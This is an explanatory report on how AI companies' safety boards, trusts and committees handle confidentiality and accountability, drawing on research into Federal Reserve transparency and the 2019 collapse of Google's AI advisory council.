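# Confidentiality and Accountability in the Deliberations of AI Companies' Safety Bodies

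## Which bodies oversee safety inside AI companies, and what do they keep secret?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set up boards, trusts, committees and advisory councils to oversee the safety and ethics of what they build. A safety body is any such group that a company creates or accepts, whatever its legal form. Some consist of company directors, others of outside academics, former officials or executives from other industries. Most meet in private. Outsiders usually learn who the members are and sometimes what they decided, but rarely how they reached their decisions.

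There are five main kinds:

- An advisory council offers outside opinions to management. Google announced one in 2019, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and closed it about a week later.
- A board of directors governs a company and can replace its chief executive, as the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.
- A trust can hold the right to elect directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, appoints and removes four of the company's seven.
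- A board committee can have power over releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from putting out a model.
- A standing panel decides individual cases. The Oversight Board set up by Meta rules on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, a narrower job than judging the safety of an AI model.

One company can have several of these bodies at once. Besides its trust, Anthropic has a safety and risk committee on its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee currently consists of two directors: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

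### Advising, deciding and appointing

Management can ignore a safety body that only advises. Other bodies make the decisions themselves, and some appoint the people who will decide but don't rule on any given model.

OpenAI (2024) created its safety committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman among its members. In September, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that extended this authority. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that the committee may now halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

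However, OpenAI's chief executive or a designated alternative, not the committee, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The committee can intervene, but a model can be released without it doing so.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly appoints directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and leadership on how to maximize the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) adds that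 the company must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The names of new directors routinely become public, but the trust's advice does not.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, call a board's decision enforceable only if the company is legally obliged to follow it and the board can take legal action to make the company comply. A contract usually does not meet this standard, because a company that breaks one owes compensation but the board cannot force it to comply. Rights based on company law, through a special class of shares or a clause in the company's charter, are stronger.

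By that test, the Anthropic trust's right to elect directors is strong, but Meta's promise to its Oversight Board looks weaker than the word "binding" suggests. In an amendment to the board's trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2023) published, Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow the Oversight Board's individual content decisions".

A board without enforceable powers still has some leverage. Schuett and colleagues point out that it can publish its decisions and provoke an outcry, that members can resign, that employees can threaten to leave and that shareholders can campaign. Most of these pressures work only if people outside the board know about the disagreement. Confidentiality therefore probably weakens an advisory body more than a body with a veto, since publicity may be the only pressure an adviser can apply.

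### Accountable to whom?

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A panel that publishes justifications for readers who can do nothing about them is therefore open but not accountable. It is also necessary to specify to whom a body is accountable, since it may answer to some people and not to others.

Management often has the most direct control over a safety body. It can dissolve an advisory council or reassign the members of an internal committee, which is a problem when the body exists to check management. Staff can also apply pressure by resigning or refusing to cooperate. Altman, for example, returned to OpenAI four days after his dismissal, following an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

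Shareholders can normally vote directors out, but their power to do so is limited at Anthropic. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the trust, whose members Anthropic (2026) describes as independent of management and investors, elects the majority of the board. Regulators can attach conditions to what a company wants to do, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI. Courts can order remedies, but only after someone with the right to sue brings a case. The public has no vote or seat, but it can take its business elsewhere or press lawmakers to act. In both cases, it relies almost entirely on what the body or the company chooses to publish.

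Both OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. People easily mistake this legal form for public accountability. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists three things to weigh: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

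This corporate form lets directors balance public interests against profit, but it does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders, as Anthropic acknowledged when explaining why it added the trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors struck that balance, but members of the public cannot.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. This arrangement provides strong formal accountability, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they largely oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, the computer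 scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. So does the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed to its board and to the committee in September 2026. Both attend meetings of the business's board as non-voting observers.

### The director's duty of confidentiality

Part of the secrecy around these bodies comes from ordinary company law. Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, which lawyers generally take to include confidentiality. A director may not share what they learn in the boardroom unless the board agrees or the law requires it. The duty covers documents, test results, and colleagues' remarks and votes.

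Because the duty of confidentiality protects the company, the board acting together can release information that no single director may. This limit matters most to a director who believes that colleagues are ignoring a danger. That director can argue, ask for the objection to be recorded in the minutes, resign, or report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but calling a journalist would usually be a breach. In return, directors get wide access, since executives can show sensitive material to people who must keep it confidential.

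Any confidentiality duties for members of an outside council or panel, who are not directors, come from a contract or the terms of their appointment. Those terms can be strict, loose or absent. Trustees take their obligations from the agreement that sets up the trust.

### Six things a body can keep secret

To call a safety body "secretive" or "transparent" is to run together six separate things, each of which a company can publish or withhold:

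1. Membership: who sits on the body.
2. Governing rules: the charter, trust agreement or bylaws that fix its powers, its membership and how members lose their seats.
3. Information received: the test results, incident reports and briefings that members see.
4. Discussion and votes: what members say and write to one another, and how each of them votes.
5. Decisions: what the body resolves to do, including a decision to do nothing.
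6. Reasons: an explanation of why it decided as it did, which need not reveal who said what.

Anthropic's trust shows how one of these can change while the others don't. On October 7, 2026, loops could name the directors the trust had elected but could not read the trust agreement, which was private and which no rule required the trust to file. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on October 22 that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. Four days later the agreement was public, though the trustees' discussions were still private. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement among the 33 exhibits to the company's share-sale filing.

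As of early December 2026, the position of the four bodies still operating was roughly as follows. "No" means that nobody routinely publishes the item.

| Body | Membership | Governing rules | Information received | Discussion and votes | Decisions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Yes | In part | No | No | Some | Seldom |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Yes | In part | No | No | No | No |
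| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Yes, since October 2026 | No | No | Appointments | In part |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes | Yes | In part | No | Yes | Yes |

It is easy to find out who sits on these bodies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names all four trustees serving in October 2026: Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the think-tank head Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when its holder left to work at Anthropic.

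Disclosure of the governing rules varies more. The Oversight Board (2026) has put its full trust agreement online, including the provisions on appointing and removing trustees. For OpenAI's committee, outsiders can read the memorandum with California's attorney general, which sets out the committee's strongest power, and short descriptions of the committee's role on the company's website.

Published rules can also leave a board's authority unclear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to its board on day-to-day questions such as whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

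The Oversight Board publishes a written explanation with each of its case decisions, including some of the information that Meta supplied. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. The trustees can explain their decisions there, although a yearly commentary is a much looser obligation than giving reasons in every case. OpenAI's committee is the only one of the four bodies with an explicit power to halt a model's release, but it has no comparable routine for explaining its decisions.

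Disclosing one of the six items can reveal another, especially in a small group. A body that announces a unanimous decision also reveals how every member voted. If Anthropic's two-person safety and risk committee reported that it had approved something by majority, readers could infer that both members voted in favor.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

Defenders of closed meetings usually argue first that privacy encourages candor. Members may not say what they believe, including unwelcome doubts and dissent, if they expect to read their remarks in the newspaper. Researchers have tested this claim on committees outside the AI industry.

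Companies also keep safety reviews confidential to protect trade secrets, since the reviews cover unreleased models and launch plans that competitors would like to see. Security is a stronger reason, because a report on how a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network is as useful to an attacker as to the people who must fix the problem.

A safety body may also need to protect the identities of employees who confide in it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or misrepresent information, deliver it late, or hide the important part in a long document. They suggest that a board build good relationships with a few trusted employees and cross-check what it hears. Few employees would risk confiding in a board without some assurance that their names will stay private.

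These are good arguments, but they don't apply equally to all six items. The need for candor and to protect staff justifies keeping discussions and votes confidential. Trade secrets and security justify withholding much of the information a committee receives and sometimes part of its reasons, because fully explaining why it delayed a model might reveal the model's flaw. None of these arguments gives much reason to hide who the members are or what the rules allow them to do. If a governing document contains commercial secrets, a company can redact those passages and publish the rest. Anthropic did this with the supplier and investor contracts in its filing, which, according to Rijo, omit prices and revenue targets but are otherwise readable.

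The case against secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell a working safety body from a failing one. Members of a failing body may have come to see things as management does, which political scientists call capture, or they may never use their powers. They may also be independent and busy but reason badly, with nobody in a position to correct them. From outside, each of these failures looks the same as careful oversight that found nothing wrong. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed". Frazier called the selection of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the less the trustees publish, the longer it takes anyone to find out whether they were well chosen.

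Research on the design of these bodies covers transparency less than one might expect. Schuett and colleagues organize their paper around five aspects of a board: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They discuss transparency only in passing. They observe that the contract between a company and an external board is unlikely to be public, which may limit public accountability. They also argue that ethics principles do more good when published, because civil society can then hold the company to them, and warn of "ethics washing", in which a company advertises principles that don't change its conduct.

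The paper sets out options and uses examples to discuss them. It does not measure which boards reduced risk, so its remarks on openness are informed judgment rather than findings. One of its more technical points is that voting rules that look like formalities can bias a board toward inaction, because the board may be unable to adopt some decisions if the quorum or required majority is too high. This bears on what to publish, since an outsider could spot the defect by reading the charter, without seeing the minutes.

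## Do committee members speak more frankly in private?

If privacy encourages candor, committee members should voice fewer doubts once they learn that outsiders will read their remarks. This is hard to test because committees rarely switch from secrecy to openness without warning. The US Federal Reserve did so in 1993, and economists have studied the episode ever since. They have also modeled when experts who care about their reputations do better by hiding their honest opinions.

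Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued for privacy before Congress that year. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) quotes his warning that meetings could not work if members feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions would soon be made public". He expected the public record to become bland and the real debate to disappear from it.

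### How watching an expert can make the advice worse

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks when people who rely on an expert are better off not watching the expert at work. In Prat's model, the expert wants to appear able. The person relying on the expert (the principal) might observe what the expert chose or recommended (the action), and might also observe whether that choice turned out to be right (the consequence).

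Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it can describe a safety reviewer who must call a new AI model either dangerous or safe. Half of all models are dangerous and half of all reviewers are skilled. A skilled reviewer always recognizes a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one, while an unskilled reviewer guesses every time. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the reviewers themselves. The argument then runs as follows:

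1. Skilled reviewers privately conclude "dangerous" 75% of the time and unskilled ones 50% of the time, so reaching that conclusion is a sign of skill.
2. Suppose the principal sees both the recommendation and the outcome, and expects honest reports. A reviewer who calls a dangerous model safe must be unskilled. One who calls it dangerous has a 67% chance of being skilled. If the model turns out to be safe, the chance stays at 50% whatever the reviewer said.
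3. Saying "dangerous" therefore never hurts a reviewer's reputation and sometimes helps it, so even a reviewer who believes the model is safe will say it. Honest reporting breaks down. Reviewers end up giving the same answer whatever they think, and they are right half the time.
4. Suppose instead that the principal learns only whether the reviewer was right. The way to look skilled is now to be right as often as possible. Reviewers follow their own judgment and are right 62.5% of the time.

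An investor who sees a fund's returns but not its trades is in roughly the position described in step 4. Conformity here means acting as an able person is expected to act, which doesn't have to mean agreeing with the boss. In this example, conformity produces false alarms.

Publishing the expert's action has this effect only when one answer is much better evidence of skill than the other. If skilled reviewers could also recognize safe models at least 75% of the time, they would report honestly even in public, and the principal would gain by watching them. Prat also points out that the principal always learns something by looking once the expert has acted, so a promise of secrecy has to bind the principal in advance.

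In this model, the fear of being proved wrong deters the expert from conforming. The more likely the outcome is to become known, the more of the expert's conduct the principal can observe without making the advice worse. Prat therefore expects openness about decisions to go together with openness about results, and cites Sweden, where citizens can get the working papers behind a public decision only after the government has implemented it.

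However, Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that revealing consequences can also do harm when some mistakes are worse than others. An expert whose reputation depends on being right will choose whatever is most likely to be correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. The company should delay, but a reviewer who wants a good record would approve the release and be right nine times out of ten. This objection matters a great deal for AI safety, where one kind of error is probably much more harmful than the other.

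### Posturing in public and voting in secret

Committee members may also want to look loyal. The political scientist David Stasavage modeled members who represent outside groups and want those groups to see them as unbiased. As *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) summarizes the model, public debate can lead such members to posture by proposing whatever their own side most wants. On a safety body, a member with a following among AI critics might take a harder line in public than in private, and a member who hopes for another corporate board seat might take a softer one.

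Secrecy doesn't remove these concerns about reputation, because outsiders still judge members by the final decision. The economist Gilat Levy found that less able members of a closed committee can hide their weakness by voting for the option that needs less agreement to pass. If halting a release took four votes out of five, these members would tend to vote to let it go ahead. Secret votes could therefore worsen the bias toward inaction that Schuett and colleagues attribute to high voting thresholds.

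Swank and colleagues describe another way a closed committee can go wrong. In their model, able members all see the truth and therefore agree, while less able ones guess and often differ, so agreement is a sign of competence. Suppose three members start out skeptical of a change and should approve it only if all three receive favorable evidence. If they approve it, outsiders will infer that everyone agreed. The members may then be tempted to approve the change when only two of them have favorable evidence, because approval makes all three look competent.

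Theory alone can't settle whether publicity makes people conform or dissent. Hansen and colleagues note that experts who are unsure of their ability tend to follow the group, while confident ones may exaggerate their differences to stand out. Levy predicts that members who know how good they are will cast more contrarian votes under transparency.

### The Federal Reserve's accidental experiment

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates and meets eight times a year. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time.

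Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Before recording over the tapes, they typed up nearly verbatim transcripts, which they kept. Members believed that the tapes were erased, and most did not learn about the transcripts until October 1993, while a congressional committee was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. From then on, members assumed that the public would eventually read everything they said.

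This gave researchers records of the same people talking when they thought they were in private and when they knew they were not. Members did not choose the change, and most did not expect it. A few had learned about the transcripts earlier in 1993, but the measured effects tended to be larger when Hansen and colleagues left those members out.

The transcripts also showed how much disagreement the committee's votes had concealed. Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) puts the rate of disagreement over interest rates at around 30% in discussion, against 7.5% in the official votes. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers a longer period, from 1970 to 2008, and found that 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, while only 7% of formal votes were dissents. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed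 Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the low rate of formal dissent partly to the unusual power of the chair. An accurate record of a near-unanimous vote can therefore give outsiders little information about what members think.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage used this episode to study whether publishing debates makes members more reluctant to dissent. They modeled how members who care about their careers would behave in public and in private, then tested the model on 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997. They counted members as dissenting if they spoke against Greenspan's proposal, regardless of how they formally voted, and found that dissent fell after 1993. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reported an effect on opinions about both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal of where rates might go next.

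Swank and colleagues counted the dissents by voting members in the same data, leaving out 1993. Each period covers 32 meetings.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes recorded | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Dissents voiced in discussion | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Of these, by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Formal votes against the chair | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| Of these, by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |

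Dissent in discussion fell from about 15% of recorded opinions to about 8%. These are small numbers, and so much else changed between the two periods that the comparison can't rule out every other explanation. Members might have had less to argue about because of the state of the economy, for example. Swank and colleagues doubt this, since the committee changed rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one, and several of the later changes were unpopular increases.

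Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes ran a laboratory experiment in which small committees of volunteers shared information and voted under different degrees of openness. They found that openness made the groups worse at combining what their members knew. Hansen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of conformity. Because the researchers controlled how open the committees were, the result supports the idea that publicity itself causes the problem, although laboratory volunteers have much less at stake than central bankers or company directors.

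### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues accounted for the changing economy differently, by comparing newcomers with veterans. They reasoned that publicity should matter most to newcomers, whose reputations are still forming. Everyone at a given meeting faces the same economy, so if newcomers changed their behavior more than veterans did after 1993, economic conditions are unlikely to explain the difference.

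The researchers focused on the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery and compared the four years before it with the four years after. They used software to sort the members' words into 40 topics, then measured how widely each person's remarks ranged and how closely they followed the group's. They also analyzed the two parts of each meeting separately. Members first present their views of the economy, which they prepare over several weeks. They then discuss what to do about interest rates, and Greenspan opened that part by stating his own preference. Better preparation should therefore show up mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

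Across the whole committee, the policy discussion became more scripted. The average member spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. This loss of back-and-forth could be harmful, because *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran) finds that members learn from one another during meetings.

The comparison between newcomers and veterans produced evidence of both effects. The figures below show how much more a newcomer's behavior changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before 1993:

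- In the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by an extra 48%, and they covered a wider range of topics. This is what one would expect if they were doing more homework.
- In the policy discussion, newcomers made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions. They kept to a narrower set of topics, and their estimated probability of not dissenting from Greenspan rose by 3.5%.

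Hansen and colleagues asked which effect was stronger. They measured members' influence by tracking whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that the benefit from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

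The design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they found almost no effects, so newcomers and veterans were probably not already drifting apart. But the evidence for conformity is less solid than the evidence for preparation. It relies on a statistical estimate of dissent based on the topics members discussed. When the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's simpler record of whether a member dissented, the gap between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

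It is also unclear how useful the preparation was. Members who quote more figures may have studied harder, or they may want future readers to think so. A member who steers colleagues toward a topic can also be wrong about it.

### Did openness improve the recommendations?

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure how accurate members' recommendations were. They counted a recommendation as correct if it favored tighter policy in a boom or looser policy in a recession. They studied 347 meetings and 5,570 individual recommendations to estimate each member's leaning toward higher or lower interest rates, how well informed the member was, and how much the member cared about looking expert. They then used these estimates to simulate the committee under permanent secrecy and permanent openness.

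They confirmed that disagreement with the chair fell after 1993, especially among governors. Even so, members were more likely to make the correct recommendation under openness throughout the period, mainly because those who wanted to look like impartial experts suppressed their biases. Members who habitually favored high rates moved toward lower ones, and vice versa. Less dissent can therefore mean that members are hiding useful doubts or that they are suppressing their prejudices, and counting dissents doesn't show which.

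This is the best evidence against the candor argument, but it depends on the model, because the researchers could not look up the right answer for each meeting and had to infer it from economic forecasts and the pattern of recommendations. Openness also did better than secrecy in recessions but worse in booms. The finding that openness is better overall is based on the assumption that both kinds of error matter equally, which is probably not true for a safety body.

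The study also found something close to the posturing that Stasavage's theory predicts. Once their words were to be published, regional bank presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts and favored lower interest rates when it was higher than the national figure. In the simulations, larger differences between regions made recommendations less accurate when deliberations were open but had no effect when they were secret.

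### Moving the discussion to another room

Committee members can still talk privately before a meeting that is open to the public. In Swank and colleagues' model, publishing the discussion removes the temptation to distort the decision, but members still have a reason to hide their disagreements. They settle their differences in an informal pre-meeting and appear united in the official session. If everyone attends the pre-meeting, the public learns no more than it would under secrecy. If only some attend, they may settle the matter without hearing what the others know, and the decision can be worse than if the official meeting had been secret.

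Greenspan had predicted that openness would lead to one-on-one talks before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later said that Greenspan visited governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Greenspan eventually replaced these visits with a discussion at the governors' Monday board meeting, in which the regional presidents did not take part. Meyer called this discussion "a much truer give-and-take" than the official session the next day.

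The dissent figures fit this account. Dissents by governors, who worked in the same buildings and could easily meet, fell by 71% after 1993, while dissents by presidents fell by only 29%, from 31 to 22.

Nobody has a comparable record of informal talks before 1993, so it is hard to say how much they increased. Governors may also have gone quiet to protect their reputations, which Iaryczower and colleagues estimate matter more to the typical governor than to the typical Reserve Bank president. Pre-meetings cannot explain everything that changed, because Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they excluded every governor except Greenspan.

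The Fed's own rules probably limited the practice, since it broadly follows a federal open-government law that prevents the whole committee from holding a pre-meeting. A company safety body with two or five members faces no such rule and could settle a question in one phone call. If a company had to publish full minutes of its safety committee's meetings, they might well record only what members had already agreed.

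### A worked example with three members

Publicity that makes committee members prepare better but conform more can weaken the benefit of independent judgment. Suppose three members must judge whether a model is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and the majority decides, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The committee is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single member.

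If the other two members copy the chair, the committee's accuracy falls to the chair's own 70%. The same happens if only one of them copies the chair, because those two votes always form a majority, however the third member votes.

| How members vote | Accuracy of each member's own judgment | Accuracy of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 78.4% |
| One or both copy the chair | 70% | 70% |
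| One or both copy the chair | 75% | 75% |
| One or both copy the chair | 80% | 80% |
| Independently | 75% | 84.4% |

Suppose that publicity makes members copy the chair but also makes everyone prepare better. The committee gains only if the chair's accuracy rises above 78.4%. If it rises from 70% to 75%, the committee still does worse than it did in private. If each of the other two members copies the chair only half the time, the threshold drops to just over 76%.

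The last row of the table shows the best case, in which members prepare better and still think for themselves. A committee could aim for this by having members write down their judgments before the chair speaks, whether or not anyone publishes them later.

The example also shows where the case for privacy is weak. The 78.4% figure depends on members making different mistakes. If all three rely on the same company briefing and it is wrong, they will probably all be wrong too. In the extreme case, where they always make the same mistakes, the committee is right 70% of the time even in complete privacy, because the members have no independence for secrecy to protect.

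### How far this applies to AI companies

The Fed was never as secretive as most AI safety bodies are. Even before 1993, it published minutes and a record of its votes, so the studies compare private and public discussion in a committee whose decisions became known either way. They offer some support for keeping a safety body's discussions confidential, but none for hiding its decisions. The change at the Fed was also mild, since it released transcripts only after five years. Ben Bernanke, now an Anthropic trustee, chaired the Fed under this rule, and AI companies could adopt a similar delay.

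Central bankers also have unusually secure jobs. A governor's full term is 14 years, and regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms. Members of an advisory council that management can dissolve may worry less about future readers than about the executives who control their seats, and closing the meeting to the public does not ease their worry about the executives.

Even when Fed committee members thought their discussions were secret, they faced pressure inside the room. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said of those years that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". OpenAI's safety committee originally included Altman, the chief executive, so anyone with doubts about a release would have had to raise them in front of him.

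The rate-setting committee has legal authority over its decisions, so a member who persuades colleagues changes policy, but speaking just as frankly in a body that only advises may have no effect.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the Fed's results are visible. Official figures on inflation and unemployment eventually give outsiders some basis to judge a decision, and in Prat's model the prospect of being proved wrong keeps experts honest when others are watching. Safety bodies rarely get such a test. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, the reviewers may have been right or merely lucky. If they stop a release, nobody finds out what the model would have done. By Prat's reasoning, publishing each member's vote is therefore riskier for a safety body than for a central bank. But the lack of visible results also makes a closed body harder to trust, since outsiders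 can't judge it by its record.

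## Why did Google's public advisory council collapse within days?

Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council before its first meeting, leaving outsiders no record to judge. The case is therefore poor evidence about confidential discussion, and more useful as an example of what can happen when a company names the members of a safety body without explaining how it chose them.

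### Nine days in 2019

Google announced the council on March 26, 2019. Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the group would consider difficult questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet in private four times that year, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarizing the discussions and encouraged members to share general lessons in their own work.

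The eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioral economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital ethics
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
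- De Kai, a researcher in language processing

Most of the anger was about James. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019), the Heritage Foundation opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against protecting LGBTQ rights. Gibbens was controversial because Trumbull develops autonomous systems for the defense industry. Thousands of Google employees had already protested against the company's work on AI that analyzed drone footage for the US military.

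Acquisti withdrew on March 30, saying the council was not the right forum for this work. On April 1, a group of employees published a letter demanding James's removal. In the letter, which Gizmodo reproduced in full, they argued that the appointment "elevates and endorses her views". By 5:30 that afternoon, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) puts the number of employees at 2,476. The organizers also counted more than 300 supporters outside the company.

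On April 4, Google added a three-sentence note to the top of its original announcement. Google said the council could not work as planned "in the current environment", so it was ending the council and would find other ways to get outside opinions. A week later, in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), James rejected the employees' accusations of bigotry and accused Google of giving in to "the mentality of a rage mob".

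### Was publicity to blame?

Google set off the protest by naming the council's members, since employees could not object to James until then. Google had disclosed only who would sit on the council and roughly what it would do, and the council had not yet held any deliberations. Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's trust also name their members and have lasted for years, so publishing a membership list does not by itself make a safety body collapse.

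Keeping the names secret might only have delayed the row. The council had eight outside members and Google had a large, politically active workforce, so somebody would probably have leaked the list. Google would then have had to defend both the appointment and the concealment.

### Was it the choice of members?

The letter is direct evidence that the choice of members caused the protest. Google had also chosen them deliberately. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) asked people at Google how they had picked the council. They said they wanted people from varied backgrounds who knew things the company didn't, would say exactly what they thought, and could listen and change their minds. Bryson concluded that Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted.

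MIT Technology Review suggested another motive, appeasing Google's right-wing critics. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump around the time of the announcement. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish why Google invited James.

The employees had only asked Google to remove James, though, so their objections can't fully explain why it closed the whole council. Google may have wanted to avoid angering its staff by keeping James or its conservative critics by removing James.

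Google gave a different explanation. In July 2019, its vice president for government affairs, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had not acted on the petition, which only about 2% of employees had signed. He said that "a number of members" other than James had withdrawn and that the council was no longer viable. Del Guidice (2019) reported the exchange in *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel* for the Daily Signal, an outlet then tied to James's foundation.

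Acquisti is the only member known to have withdrawn publicly. Floridi had announced that he would stay, and Bryson was still defending the council. Others may have told Google privately that they were leaving, but the company never published an account that would let anyone check. Google kept secret its reasons for a decision it had already announced.

### Was it the failure to consult?

Even the members did not know who else would be on the council when they agreed to join. Floridi said so publicly, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019), and Bryson recalls receiving the names later by email. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, called this "a huge mistake" in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*.

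Employees had no say either. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee, said staff had been asking the company to involve marginalized people (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*).

If Google had consulted beforehand, it would have learned of the objection to James while it could still change the list without a public defeat, or prepare to defend it. The letter's signatories would probably still have opposed her. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that the discussion might have gone differently if Google had explained its selection criteria and its goals for the council.

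Google had little reason to withhold those criteria. Bryson published them after the council closed, and they contained no trade secrets, security risks or confidential remarks by members. Bryson had expected Google to explain its decision or improve it, and wrote on Twitter that "the people who called me naive were right".

### Was it the lack of power?

The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, described membership as unpaid and toothless. Members would also have had very little time to advise a company with products in dozens of fields. Bryson says they expected to spend a full day of their first meeting testing a proposed policy on face recognition, and that this was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from them, which implies a total of four days a year or less.

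Bryson did not see this as a defect. Google wanted outsiders to challenge its thinking and never intended to give them executive control. The council also had some freedom over its agenda. According to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, Walker told reporters that Google wanted to see what the members would choose to discuss.

The council's lack of power explains why it was so easy to close. Google only had to edit a blog post, without breaking a contract, amending a charter or winning a vote. The lack of power does not explain the protest well, because the signatories objected to James having any influence at Google, and a council with a veto would have given them more to fear.

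The most plausible account combines three of these explanations. The choice of James caused the protest, Google was unprepared for it because it had failed to consult, and the council's weakness made closing it the easiest response. Publicity had more effect on the timing of these events than on whether they happened.

### What a council that never met can show

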